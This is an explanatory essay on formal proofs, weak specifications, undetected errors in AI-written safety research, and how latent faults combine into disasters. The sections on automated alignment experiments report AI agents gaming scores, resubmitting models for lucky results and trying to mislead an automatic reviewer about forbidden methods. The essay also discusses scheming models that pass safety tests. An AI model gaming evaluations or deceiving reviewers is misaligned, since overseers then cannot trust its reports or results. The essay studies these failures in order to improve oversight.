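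OpenAI's release of 6 October used this method on a larger scale. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the 372 results in the release, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Leech et al. also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. People who know the fields could manage that check for 156 results, while refereeing all the proofs by hand would take far longer.

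Formalising old work can also expose latent errors. In November the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

### Two proofs from autumn 2026

Christopher Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, says that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and finished a Lean version the next day, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). Helfgott's proof got the same kind of check only after 13 years.

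The checker established that the theorem in the Lean file follows from Lean's axioms. It could not establish that the file's definitions describe the waves Sogge had in mind, which takes someone who knows both the subject and Lean. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the machine-checked proof as partial, so it does not cover everything in the written version. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

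The second result concerns multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers. The usual method takes about *n*³ steps, and many researchers expected the best possible method to take barely more than *n*². In November, OpenAI's models proved that the best possible method takes about *n*^2.25 steps.

Maier read the short formal statement. It describes programs that may add, subtract and multiply, and must give exact answers. Each operation counts as one unit. The theorem is that the lowest achievable exponent for such programs is 9/4, whichever standard number system they use. The written version also allows division and gives a minimum number of operations for every grid size, neither of which the Lean proof covers. The gap over division is small, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent in infinite number systems.

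On 5 December the website Go Check Yourself published a check of this proof, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). The site rebuilt the 257,771 lines of Lean code and ran them through two kernels, one written in C++ and the other in Rust. Both accepted the proof. A bad proof could have passed both kernels only if they had matching faults.

Go Check Yourself also looked for a problem that no kernel can detect. It used part of OpenAI's work to prove that any circuit that tests a long list for repeated entries must exceed a certain size. If the definitions accidentally ruled out every such circuit, the theorem would still be true, but only because there would be no circuits for it to apply to. To rule this out, the site built a working circuit for every list size it covered and had Lean check those too.

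### Verified software and weak specifications

The same method can show that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. Unlike a test, such a proof covers every input. In the language Dafny, programmers write the specification next to the code. Dafny's verifier turns both into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which searches for a proof. Users have to trust both the translation and the solver, which is more than they have to trust with Lean's kernel.

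Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and writes this specification:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The "ensures" line requires every number in the result *b* to be no greater than any number after it. The only line of actual code returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the verifier accepts the program even though it discards its input.

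The programmer forgot to require that the result contain the same numbers as the input. One more line fixes this:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records which numbers are in a list and how often each occurs. If the specification requires the output to be in order and to have the same multiset as the input, the verifier rejects a program that always returns an empty list, and any program that passes does sort. Sorting may still be the wrong thing to do. When Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically, it could have supplied a correct proof that they were in alphabetical order, but the proof would not have shown whether that order suited the poll.

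AI models also write specifications that are too weak. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) use the term "vacuous verification" for cases where a model satisfies the verifier with a trivial specification without solving the problem. To catch these cases, they ran the verified programs on test cases collected by competitive programmers and read the specifications by hand. Ordinary tests are useful here because their writers had not seen the model's specification.

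Another way to find a weak specification is to check deliberately wrong programs against it. If a program that always returns an empty list passes, the specification needs more work. An AI system could generate hundreds of such programs in minutes, though it might overlook the same requirement as the person who wrote the specification.

### How much software people verify

Verified software is rare. Erfan and colleagues cite a count of about 779 Dafny results on GitHub, compared with more than 5 million repositories for popular languages such as Java and Python. Dafny is only one of several languages for verified programming, so these figures don't give the overall share of software that is verified, but it is surely tiny. Most verified programs are used where a fault would be especially damaging. Amazon has used Dafny for the code that controls who can access what in its cloud service, and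 Intel has used it for an encryption library.

The main reason is how much work the proofs take. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took eleven person-years. The proof for CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, is more than three times the size of the compiler.

AI is reducing the work needed to produce the proofs. Erfan and colleagues gave seven openly available models 11 programming problems. With only a description of the problem, five of the models produced no verified programs in five attempts. The best, Gemma 4-31B, solved 6 of the 11. When the researchers supplied the function's inputs and outputs and let the models respond to the verifier's error messages, GPT-OSS-120B went from solving none to solving 9. Gemma's best result with error messages was 10. These models are much weaker than those that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, and the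 problems were small, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best models can do with large programs.

The work of writing specifications is harder to reduce. Before the experiment, the researchers spent about 300 hours writing 60 verified programs and another 50 hours settling disagreements. That is almost six hours per program, even though contest descriptions had already stated the problems carefully.

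A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) is more hopeful. Formal verification cannot show that a specification is right, but when proofs take less time and effort, it is easier to try out a specification and revise it. A programmer who gets a proof in a minute can quickly discover the empty-list problem and add the missing line.

### What a proof leaves out

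In mathematics, the main risk is a formal statement that differs from the intended one. noze calls the result "a theorem that is true and off target". The counterexamples that used a graph with a single point were such errors. Referees who work through a proof sometimes notice that an assumption is never used, or that the result seems too easy. If a machine checks the steps, fewer people may read them, and this accidental check may disappear. A researcher in the field complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that having a Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

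The hospital's liver-damage routine would have the same problem. An engineer might specify the rate as the share of discharged patients with liver damage. The faulty routine calculates exactly that, so a verifier would prove that the routine behind the hospital's 1 in 500 figure meets its specification.

A proof about software also depends on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the contents of the next row. A proof about the program can't rule this out unless it models the chip. A corrected version of the vaccine refrigerator program could come with a proof that it returns "ok" only after the database confirms storing the reading. That proof would not help if the database later lost the reading, or if the sensor had fallen off the refrigerator.

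Many important claims have no formal statement. A checker can confirm the arithmetic in a drug trial, but it can't confirm whether the drug damages livers, because the evidence for that depends on what happened to the patients and how well doctors recorded it. The same limit applies to most of science and nearly all policy analysis.

### Where undetected errors will gather

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to verify, where it has improved rapidly, and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they tested leading agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve, so the result may not last. One likely reason for the gap is that a checker can score millions of attempts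 during training, while judging a research paper takes an expert's time.

If they are right, undetected errors will be concentrated in open-ended work, because AI makes more mistakes there and no program can catch them all. Suppose a company's agents produce 500 pieces of work that a proof checker can handle and 500 that it can't, and 25 in each group contain a latent error. Using the checker leaves one error in the first group, in a specification. The total falls from 50 to 26, but 25 of those 26 are in work that the checker can't handle. A manager who judges the agents by their checked work will see an error rate of 0.2 percent and may assume that it applies to the rest, where the rate is 5 percent.

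The company could instead move the reviewers who used to check the first group to the second. Reviewers there would have about twice as much time for each piece of work, and the total would fall further. Proof checking could then reduce errors even in work that nobody can formalise, if managers don't respond by employing fewer reviewers.

People can also move some work into the first group by writing specifications for it. At the hospital, an engineer and a liver specialist would have to agree on what the rate means, including how the calculation should treat a patient who has no discharge date. That conversation might expose the fault before anyone ran a verifier.

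## Undetected errors in AI-produced safety research

A proof checker cannot confirm that an AI system is safe, because nobody knows how to write that claim as a specification. An engineer and a liver specialist can write one for a rate, since they can agree on what the rate means. AI developers are nonetheless giving AI more of the research that supports claims of safety. An undetected error in this research could lead a company to release a dangerous system that it believed was safe, even if no AI system had tried to deceive anyone.

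Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe this danger in the most detail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They study alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A leading proposal for making very capable AI safe is to have AI do most of this research.

### How an honest safety assessment could go wrong

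The proposal works in rounds. An AI agent that people have good reason to trust helps human researchers study its more capable successor. They produce a *safety assessment*, an overall judgement of how likely the successor is to be safe. If the assessment is good enough, the successor is deployed and helps assess the next system. AI does a larger share of the research in each round.

The assessment has to estimate the chance that the successor is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent is not scheming, so nobody sabotages the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to make the successor safe, because people would then at least know they had failed. They worry about an assessment that is confident but wrong even though everyone did honest work.

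Their argument starts with what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. Some are easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus, even without being able to say how. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905.

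Safety research requires many difficult judgements. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they test whether it answers honestly, try their methods on weaker models, or look for warning signs in its internal computations. They then have to judge how well these results predict the powerful system's behaviour in real use. If people make these judgements badly, an agent that learns from their approval will too.

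Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI's errors in safety research may be harder to spot than people's. Training AI on approval favours errors that reviewers miss. Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers do not look for them. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested for scheming by naming a test file `scheming_test.py`. Agents with the same training may repeat each other's mistakes. Agents also produce so much research that people cannot follow how all the results depend on one another. Finally, the case that an AI far more capable than people is safe may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

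These reasons differ in strength. The growth in volume is well documented, and there is some evidence that models share errors. Unfamiliar mistakes may be harder to notice, but they may also stand out, as that file name would to anyone who saw it. Arguments beyond human understanding are a problem for the future. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch.

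### Ten papers that share one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every result in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the successor is not scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but all ten may assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, and then they could all be misleading for the same reason.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers initially estimate a 1 in 5 chance that the successor is scheming. Each paper reports a test that the successor passed. A safe system always passes. A scheming system has a 50 percent chance of passing if the assumption behind the test is right, and always passes if the assumption is wrong. Each assumption has a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

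A scheming system therefore passes one test with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. If each paper rests on its own assumption, the probability of passing all ten is 0.55^10, or about 0.25 percent. If all ten rest on the same assumption, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10, or about 10 percent. Writing *q* for this probability, the chance that a system that passed every test is scheming is

0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8)

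| Tests passed | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,580 | 1 in 41 |
| 20 | 1 in 620,000 | 1 in 41 |

After ten tests, the risk is almost 40 times higher if the tests share an assumption than if each relies on a separate one, and another ten tests of the same kind barely reduce it. One further test with a different assumption would reduce the risk to 1 in 73. Each paper states its own uncertainty correctly, so a reviewer who checked the papers separately would miss the error, which comes from multiplying their results as if they were independent.

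Real connections between papers can be harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can be dependent as a group even if every pair of them is independent. A new ability can also undermine many papers at once. If the successor learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it could not would become unreliable. An agent could make the papers easier to combine by selecting a few key ones, but people would then have to trust its selection.

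Most sciences can survive such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Physicists lost little by believing in the aether for decades. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, people may discover the error only when the system does something catastrophic. This risk applies mainly to future systems. Current systems are weak enough that developers can usually survive a wrong assessment and learn from it, though methods that work on current systems may fail on more capable ones.

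### Which safety research people can evaluate

The problem is more serious the more safety research relies on judgements that people make badly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, researchers try to improve a metric, such as how often a model cheats. Other work is more like physics or biology, where people can run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because people can only think and argue about it, as they do in philosophy.

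Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues because a lot of safety research is experimental. If AI could do experimental work as well as the best human researchers, people could use it to test and improve their methods for judging the research that isn't experimental. He is cautiously optimistic that building trustworthy AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances that experiments cannot test. Companies also want AI to do well on hard-to-judge tasks in medicine and business, so they have a commercial reason to improve evaluation.

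He sees limits to this hope because the improvements may come too late and mistakes elsewhere do less harm. If an error ruins a training run, the company can start another, but it may get no second chance after a critical flaw in a safety case. People also judge work partly by who produced it. A detective may believe Bob's detailed alibi because Bob probably could not have invented it, but the same detail would be weak evidence if Bob were superintelligent. Similarly, a researcher usually knows that her colleagues are trying to get the right answer, but she has less evidence that an AI system is.

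A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found very different numbers. Choosing between them requires understanding what each experiment measured. This makes Carlsmith's distinction between empirical and conceptual research less sharp, but a biologist who chooses the wrong number can usually find out by running another experiment.

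Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. His optimism therefore applies mostly to the experiments that go into an assessment. In the example above, AI could run all ten tests perfectly and the conclusion could still be far too confident. Human experts might well notice what ten papers have in common, but they would probably need AI's help with ten thousand. The AI would then have to be trustworthy on the kind of task that is hard to judge.

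### Poor work or deliberate deception

Some researchers think this kind of failure is more likely than scheming. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) finds it plausible that, as John Wentworth claims, catastrophe would typically come about through "slop", AI work that looks good at first glance but is wrong. In Wentworth's scenario, a laboratory asks an early but useful AI system how to make superintelligence safe. The system gives a convincing but wrong answer, and the laboratory cannot test it without building the superintelligence.

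Demski based his view partly on his experience of asking models for new mathematical proofs. The models often assumed what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the holes in o1's proofs. He concluded that models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming correct.

Steven Byrnes replied that AI that produces slop is almost the same thing as "AI that doesn't work very well". He asked why a system whose safety ideas sound good but fail would have successful ideas for making AI more capable. He also thought it hardly mattered whether the system gave a wrong answer, admitted that it did not know, or was misaligned, because in each case people would still build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe.

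Demski answered that people can quickly test whether a change makes a system more capable today, and so discard the ideas that fail, but they cannot quickly test the change's long-term effects. He had watched a developer call a new programming tool magic after a few simple examples, then grow less impressed over several hours. He expected later systems to remain impressive for weeks or months before anyone noticed the problem.

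Later evidence favours Demski on this point. Kapoor and colleagues describe a gap between AI's easily checked work and its open-ended research, which suggests that the same system can do well at one and badly at the other.

Byrnes also argues that finding errors in safety research prevents a disaster only if the developer would stop on learning that it had no solution. Demski accepts that much of his own case depends on this. An honest "I don't know" is better than a convincing wrong answer only if someone acts on it. The two also disagree about working to make AI less sloppy, which Byrnes suspects would bring dangerous abilities closer by about as much as helpful ones.

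### Experiments with automated safety researchers

Experiments show that AI can do useful safety research when people give it a score to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This imitates people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

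One of the agents' best ideas gave no significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The team tried only one way of adapting it and suspected that a better one existed. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it could guess the labels without using the weak teacher.

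A larger experiment followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten known problems, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small model. They read earlier research, shared their results and could train the model for about half an hour per attempt. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

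The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each problem. On each benchmark, they measured the fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored 0, while one that closed 40 percent on all three scored 40 percent. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

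To check whether the improvements were real, they used a separate benchmark that the agents had never seen. For all ten problems, the top method beat the original model on this benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was inflated by being the best of about 150 attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

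Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases, agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a lucky score. In eight cases, they tried to mislead the automatic reviewer about a forbidden method. None of the 39 became a method the researchers reported. However, the count includes only cheating that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8, which had made the attempts, also made the final judgment on the suspicious ones.

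In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a simulated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This trial is closer to the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same kind of audit, so the result is weaker evidence than a result on a test it had not seen.

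This is good evidence that AI can reduce a known problem that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues say they chose an easier case than the one that worries Bowkis and colleagues, since a method's success was measured on benchmarks. People had to choose those benchmarks, and the choice mattered because gains did not carry over to other benchmarks when agents worked to improve only one. If nobody has thought to measure a problem, an agent has no score to improve. No agent in the experiment had to decide whether a model was safe overall.

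*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks instead of improving scores on them, and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents were not good enough at locating cheats in research. Wen and colleagues concluded that designing evaluations is becoming the bottleneck. Together, these findings suggest that human researchers should spend more time deciding what to measure and less time raising scores.

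### Possible remedies

One approach is to break a hard judgement into easier parts. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to settle only one disputed point. This can work well for a chain of reasoning, where one false step invalidates the argument. But some parts of a safety assessment still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is to its successor.

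Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods do not handle combining uncertain, connected results. Ten people could each check one of the ten papers and get the right answer, and the estimate of total risk would still be wrong. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on which, and these would help with known connections. Assigning someone to look for a single mistake that could undermine many papers would also help.

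Another approach is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and then design a new experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, though, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. Carlsmith suggests studying how skills carry over in cases where people know the answers. Researchers could train a model on the easiest physics problems, see how well it does on harder ones, and use the result to estimate its performance on problems too hard for them to check. The estimate is reliable only if the trend continues on those problems.

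Planting errors would at least measure how well people and tools detect them. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in research papers while another team looks for them with AI's help. Suppose reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones. If real errors are as likely to be found as planted ones, about 10 real errors remain. If they are only half as likely to be found, about 50 remain.

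Tests on ordinary papers show how much the results depend on which errors are planted. Litvak had to discard his first set because AI models found them too easily. In the final test, no system noticed certain omissions, such as the removal of a psychology paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Running the same model three times did not reveal any more errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), which used machine learning papers, errors written by GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

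There has been less progress on testing safety researchers themselves. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving them faulty AI work without warning to see whether they notice. If they miss simple flaws, they will probably miss complicated ones too. The author now thinks the plan mostly does not work in its current form. The closest attempt the author mentions is an experiment in which several teams examined a model that others had tampered with.

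A poor result in such a test would be more informative than a good one, because people can only plant errors they have thought of, which excludes mistaken assumptions that the whole field shares and hasn't noticed. Using finished research would partly solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from real projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ended, and comparing the agents' conclusions with what the researchers eventually found. Projects in which experts first reached the wrong conclusion would be especially useful, because they contain errors that experts missed.

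## How latent errors combine into disasters

A wrong safety assessment need not lead to disaster, because a company can also monitor an AI system, limit what it can reach and switch it off. Most dangerous technology has several such defences, and an error in one usually does no harm while the others work. The British psychologist James Reason developed the best-known theory of how they can all fail at once.

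### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason first studied motion sickness and disorientation. He became interested in everyday slips in the 1970s, after he spooned cat food into his teapot, as Larouzee and Le Coze recount in *Good and bad reasons* (2020). After a run of disasters in the 1980s, he began studying whole organisations.

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished two kinds of human failure that contribute to accidents. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, usually by someone at the controls, such as a pilot or a train driver. A latent failure is an earlier decision or action whose harmful effects can lie dormant for years until something triggers them. It usually comes from people far from the controls, such as designers, managers and maintenance staff. Reason later called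 them latent conditions, because the decisions that create them are not always mistakes.

He compared latent errors to germs that a person carries without falling ill. The more of them a system contains, the more likely it is that some will be triggered. He cited an analysis of 180 incidents at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984, which listed 387 root causes. Only about 8 percent of these began with operators. Most of the others came from maintenance or from decisions by managers, though such figures depend on how far back investigators look for a root cause.

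Reason (2000), in *Human error*, pictured a system's defences, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns and trained operators, as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses in the defences, and unlike the holes in real cheese, they keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. Active failures tend to make short-lived holes, while latent conditions can make holes that last for years.

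A disaster can also happen without any active failure. Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, therefore includes a path from latent conditions directly to the defences. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as examples, because nothing the crews did contributed to either.

Reason often discussed the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. The operators were running an electrical test meant to make the reactor safer, and the test plan required them to switch off the emergency cooling system. Later, as they improvised at an unfamiliar and increasingly unstable power level, they switched off the remaining defences too.

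Those were active failures, but the latent conditions were much older. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) draws on an account by the Soviet nuclear engineer Medvedev. A safety committee in Moscow had known about the planned test since January and did not stop it. For 35 years, the authorities had kept nuclear power station accidents secret even from people who worked in the industry, so nobody could learn from them. Reason argued that the layers of a well-defended system are so varied that only something widespread, such as an organisation's culture, can weaken all of them at once.

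### Criticism of the theory

Investigators can say after an explosion which weaknesses combined to cause it, but beforehand they may see hundreds without knowing which ones matter. Reason wrote in 1990 that his comparison of latent failures to germs would fail if people could identify the failures only in hindsight. He wanted general measures of a system's health, similar to blood pressure, and evidence that they predicted accidents. In 2006 he acknowledged that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, and said he had never intended it as a scientific model of that kind.

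Other critics complain that the model gives no guidance on what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace. Larouzee and Le Coze report that in Perneger's 2005 survey of health professionals who regularly used the model, only 30 percent recognised that an active error was one of the holes.

The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel, Sidney Dekker and Nancy Leveson consider the model too static and linear to describe accidents in which causes and effects interact. This is partly a criticism of the picture, since Reason's text describes holes that move. Leveson also objects that the model assumes the barriers are independent. Hopkins defends Reason against most of her criticisms, but agrees that real barriers often depend on each other. In his view, major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, rather than because of an extremely improbable coincidence.

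Reason himself wrote in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards looking for causes remote from the accident in time and place. Young and colleagues warned in 2004 that investigators who applied the model rigidly could look for latent causes when an ordinary mistake was mainly to blame. The same could happen with AI-written code, because anyone who searches enough of it after an accident will find a fault, whether or not that fault contributed.

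### Four defences against one accident

Suppose a country has 50,000 waterworks, each with four defences against putting too much chlorine in the water. The controller limits the dose, a sensor shuts off the pump, an alarm calls an operator, and an analyser closes the pipe to the town. Somewhere in the country, dosing equipment goes wrong 1,000 times a day. Engineers call each such occasion a demand on the defences. If each defence fails on 1 percent of demands, independently of the others, the probability that all four fail is

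0.01^4 = 0.00000001

This is once in 100 million demands, so a town gets dangerous water about once in 274 years.

Now suppose coding agents update the software of all four defences, and unnoticed faults raise each failure rate to 5 percent. The probability that all four fail on a given demand rises to 0.05^4, or 1 in 160,000. All four would then fail together once every 160 days, 625 times as often as before. Yet an engineer who tests one defence 20 times has a 36 percent chance of seeing no failure.

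Both calculations assume that the defences fail independently. But an agent might have given all four programs the same routine for reading the chlorine level, and the routine might return zero when it loses its connection. In the table's last column, each defence still fails on 1 percent of demands, but one in a hundred of those failures disables all four at once.

| | Each fails 1% of the time | Each fails 5% of the time | Each fails 1% of the time, with a shared fault |
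|---|---|---|---|
| All four defences fail | Once in 274 years | Every 160 days | Every 10 days |
| The first three fail and the last one works | About every 3 years | About every 8 days | About every 3 years |

The shared fault causes 16 times as many accidents as a fivefold rise in every failure rate, and testing each defence separately would not reveal the fault.

The bottom row shows how much warning people get. When each defence fails 5 percent of the time, there are about 19 near misses for every accident, so anyone collecting reports from the whole country would probably see the problem before a town got dangerous water. Reason called near misses "free lessons" and considered a good system for reporting them essential. With the shared fault, near misses are as rare as they were at the start, so people are likely to learn of the problem only when an accident happens.

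These figures are invented. Real ones would be hard to get, because measuring how much unnoticed faults in AI-produced code weaken a set of defences would require testing all the defences together, under the conditions in which they have to work.

### How far the comparison with industrial accidents goes

Like Reason's latent conditions, a fault in AI-written software enters the system long before any harm occurs, far from the people who must deal with the consequences. Reason's explanation of why weaknesses accumulate also applies. More production brings quick, clear results, while spending on safety has uncertain effects, and convincing evidence of danger may come only after an accident. Similarly, a software company can count the changes its AI agents complete each day, but not the failures that a slower review would have prevented.

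People often know about a latent condition, whereas a latent error is by definition one that nobody has noticed. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for at the bank's Singapore office. The bank's treasurer later said that "there was always something else more pressing". A manager who takes reports seriously can deal with a weakness like that, but there is no report of a latent error to act on until someone searches for it.

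Reason also wrote mainly about places with an obvious hazard and a known set of defences. Nuclear plant operators can list the barriers between the fuel and the public. Nobody has such a list for the many programs, studies and analyses that a country depends on, so it is harder to tell which errors weaken defences against the same hazard.

Finally, many latent errors do harm without a trigger. The public inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, lists Reason's 1990 paper among its evidence. Horizon showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over more than a decade. Several safeguards failed, including the courts, but there was no single moment when the failures coincided. The software kept producing wrong figures that people believed.

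Once someone understands a software fault, people can search for it in other programs and repair it far more quickly than they could rebuild a badly designed reactor.

### The argument from accumulation to catastrophe

The general argument that accumulated errors could cause a catastrophe has four premises:

1. AI-produced work that people rely on contains a large and growing number of errors that nobody has noticed.
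2. Some of these errors are in defences against a catastrophe, or in systems that could cause one.
3. On some occasion, enough of the defences will fail together.
4. The damage will then be too great or too fast for people to stop and repair.

If all four are true, a catastrophe could happen even if no AI system has a persistent goal.

The first premise, that the total number of unnoticed errors is growing, has the best evidence. AI writes close to half of new code, ordinary tests and reviews miss many faults, and open-source maintainers repair reported flaws more slowly than new reports arrive. The growth is still an inference, because nobody can count unnoticed errors. Better AI checking could also reverse the trend.

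The evidence for the second premise is mostly indirect. The old flaws in server firmware and in the control software of particle accelerators show that important systems can contain serious unnoticed errors, but people wrote that code. The operators of the most dangerous equipment tend to change their software slowly, which keeps out new AI-written faults but can leave older faults in place.

The third premise is more doubtful, because mistakes aren't aimed at a common target. Suppose a waterworks runs 1,000 programs. A saboteur who could plant only four faults would put one in each of the four defences. If four programs became faulty at random, the probability that they would be those four is 1 in 41 billion. This is a good reason to fear a scheming AI system more than a careless one that introduces the same number of faults.

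But careless systems can make many more mistakes. If 100 of the 1,000 programs are faulty, the chance that all four of a waterworks' defences are faulty is about 1 in 10,600, so about five of the 50,000 waterworks would have faults in all four. Chance alone could therefore cause disasters, but they would probably be in different towns, and each would be local. A nationwide disaster would need a common cause, such as many copies of one model making the same mistake, or a tightly coupled system in which one failure quickly sets off others.

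An attacker could also search for faults that can be exploited together. The attacker would then intend the harm, even though the AI system that wrote the faulty code had no harmful goal.

The accidents Reason analysed are good evidence that weaknesses combine within one organisation. The claim that they could combine across a society rests mostly on judgement. Different models do make the same errors in tests, but those tests do not measure how often a shared error would disable several defences at the same time.

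### Past survival, backups and margins

Societies have relied on faulty software and false findings for decades. Much of the web ran on PHP while it had two critical flaws, and governments cited Reinhart and Rogoff's faulty figures on public debt. Some errors did serious damage, but people recovered, as they did from the nine-hour AT&T outage. Anyone who predicts that more such errors will cause a catastrophe has to explain why they have not caused one already.

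This is strong evidence that a large stock of errors does not always lead to collapse, but weaker evidence about rare events. By the 3/*n* rule, after fifty years without a catastrophe we can be 95 percent confident only that the risk was below about 6 percent a year. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, and AI is changing how much work people produce, how similar the errors in it are and how well anyone understands it. The historical record cannot settle whether those changes are large enough to matter.

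People also protect themselves against errors they have not found. Engineers build bridges to carry more than the expected load, hospitals have generators, and companies keep copies of their data. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) describes complex systems as heavily and successfully defended, so a catastrophe requires several failures. These protections are especially valuable against latent errors because they work without anyone knowing what the error is. A paper record of a patient's dose helps whether the hospital's computer fails because of a bad update, a flood or an attack.

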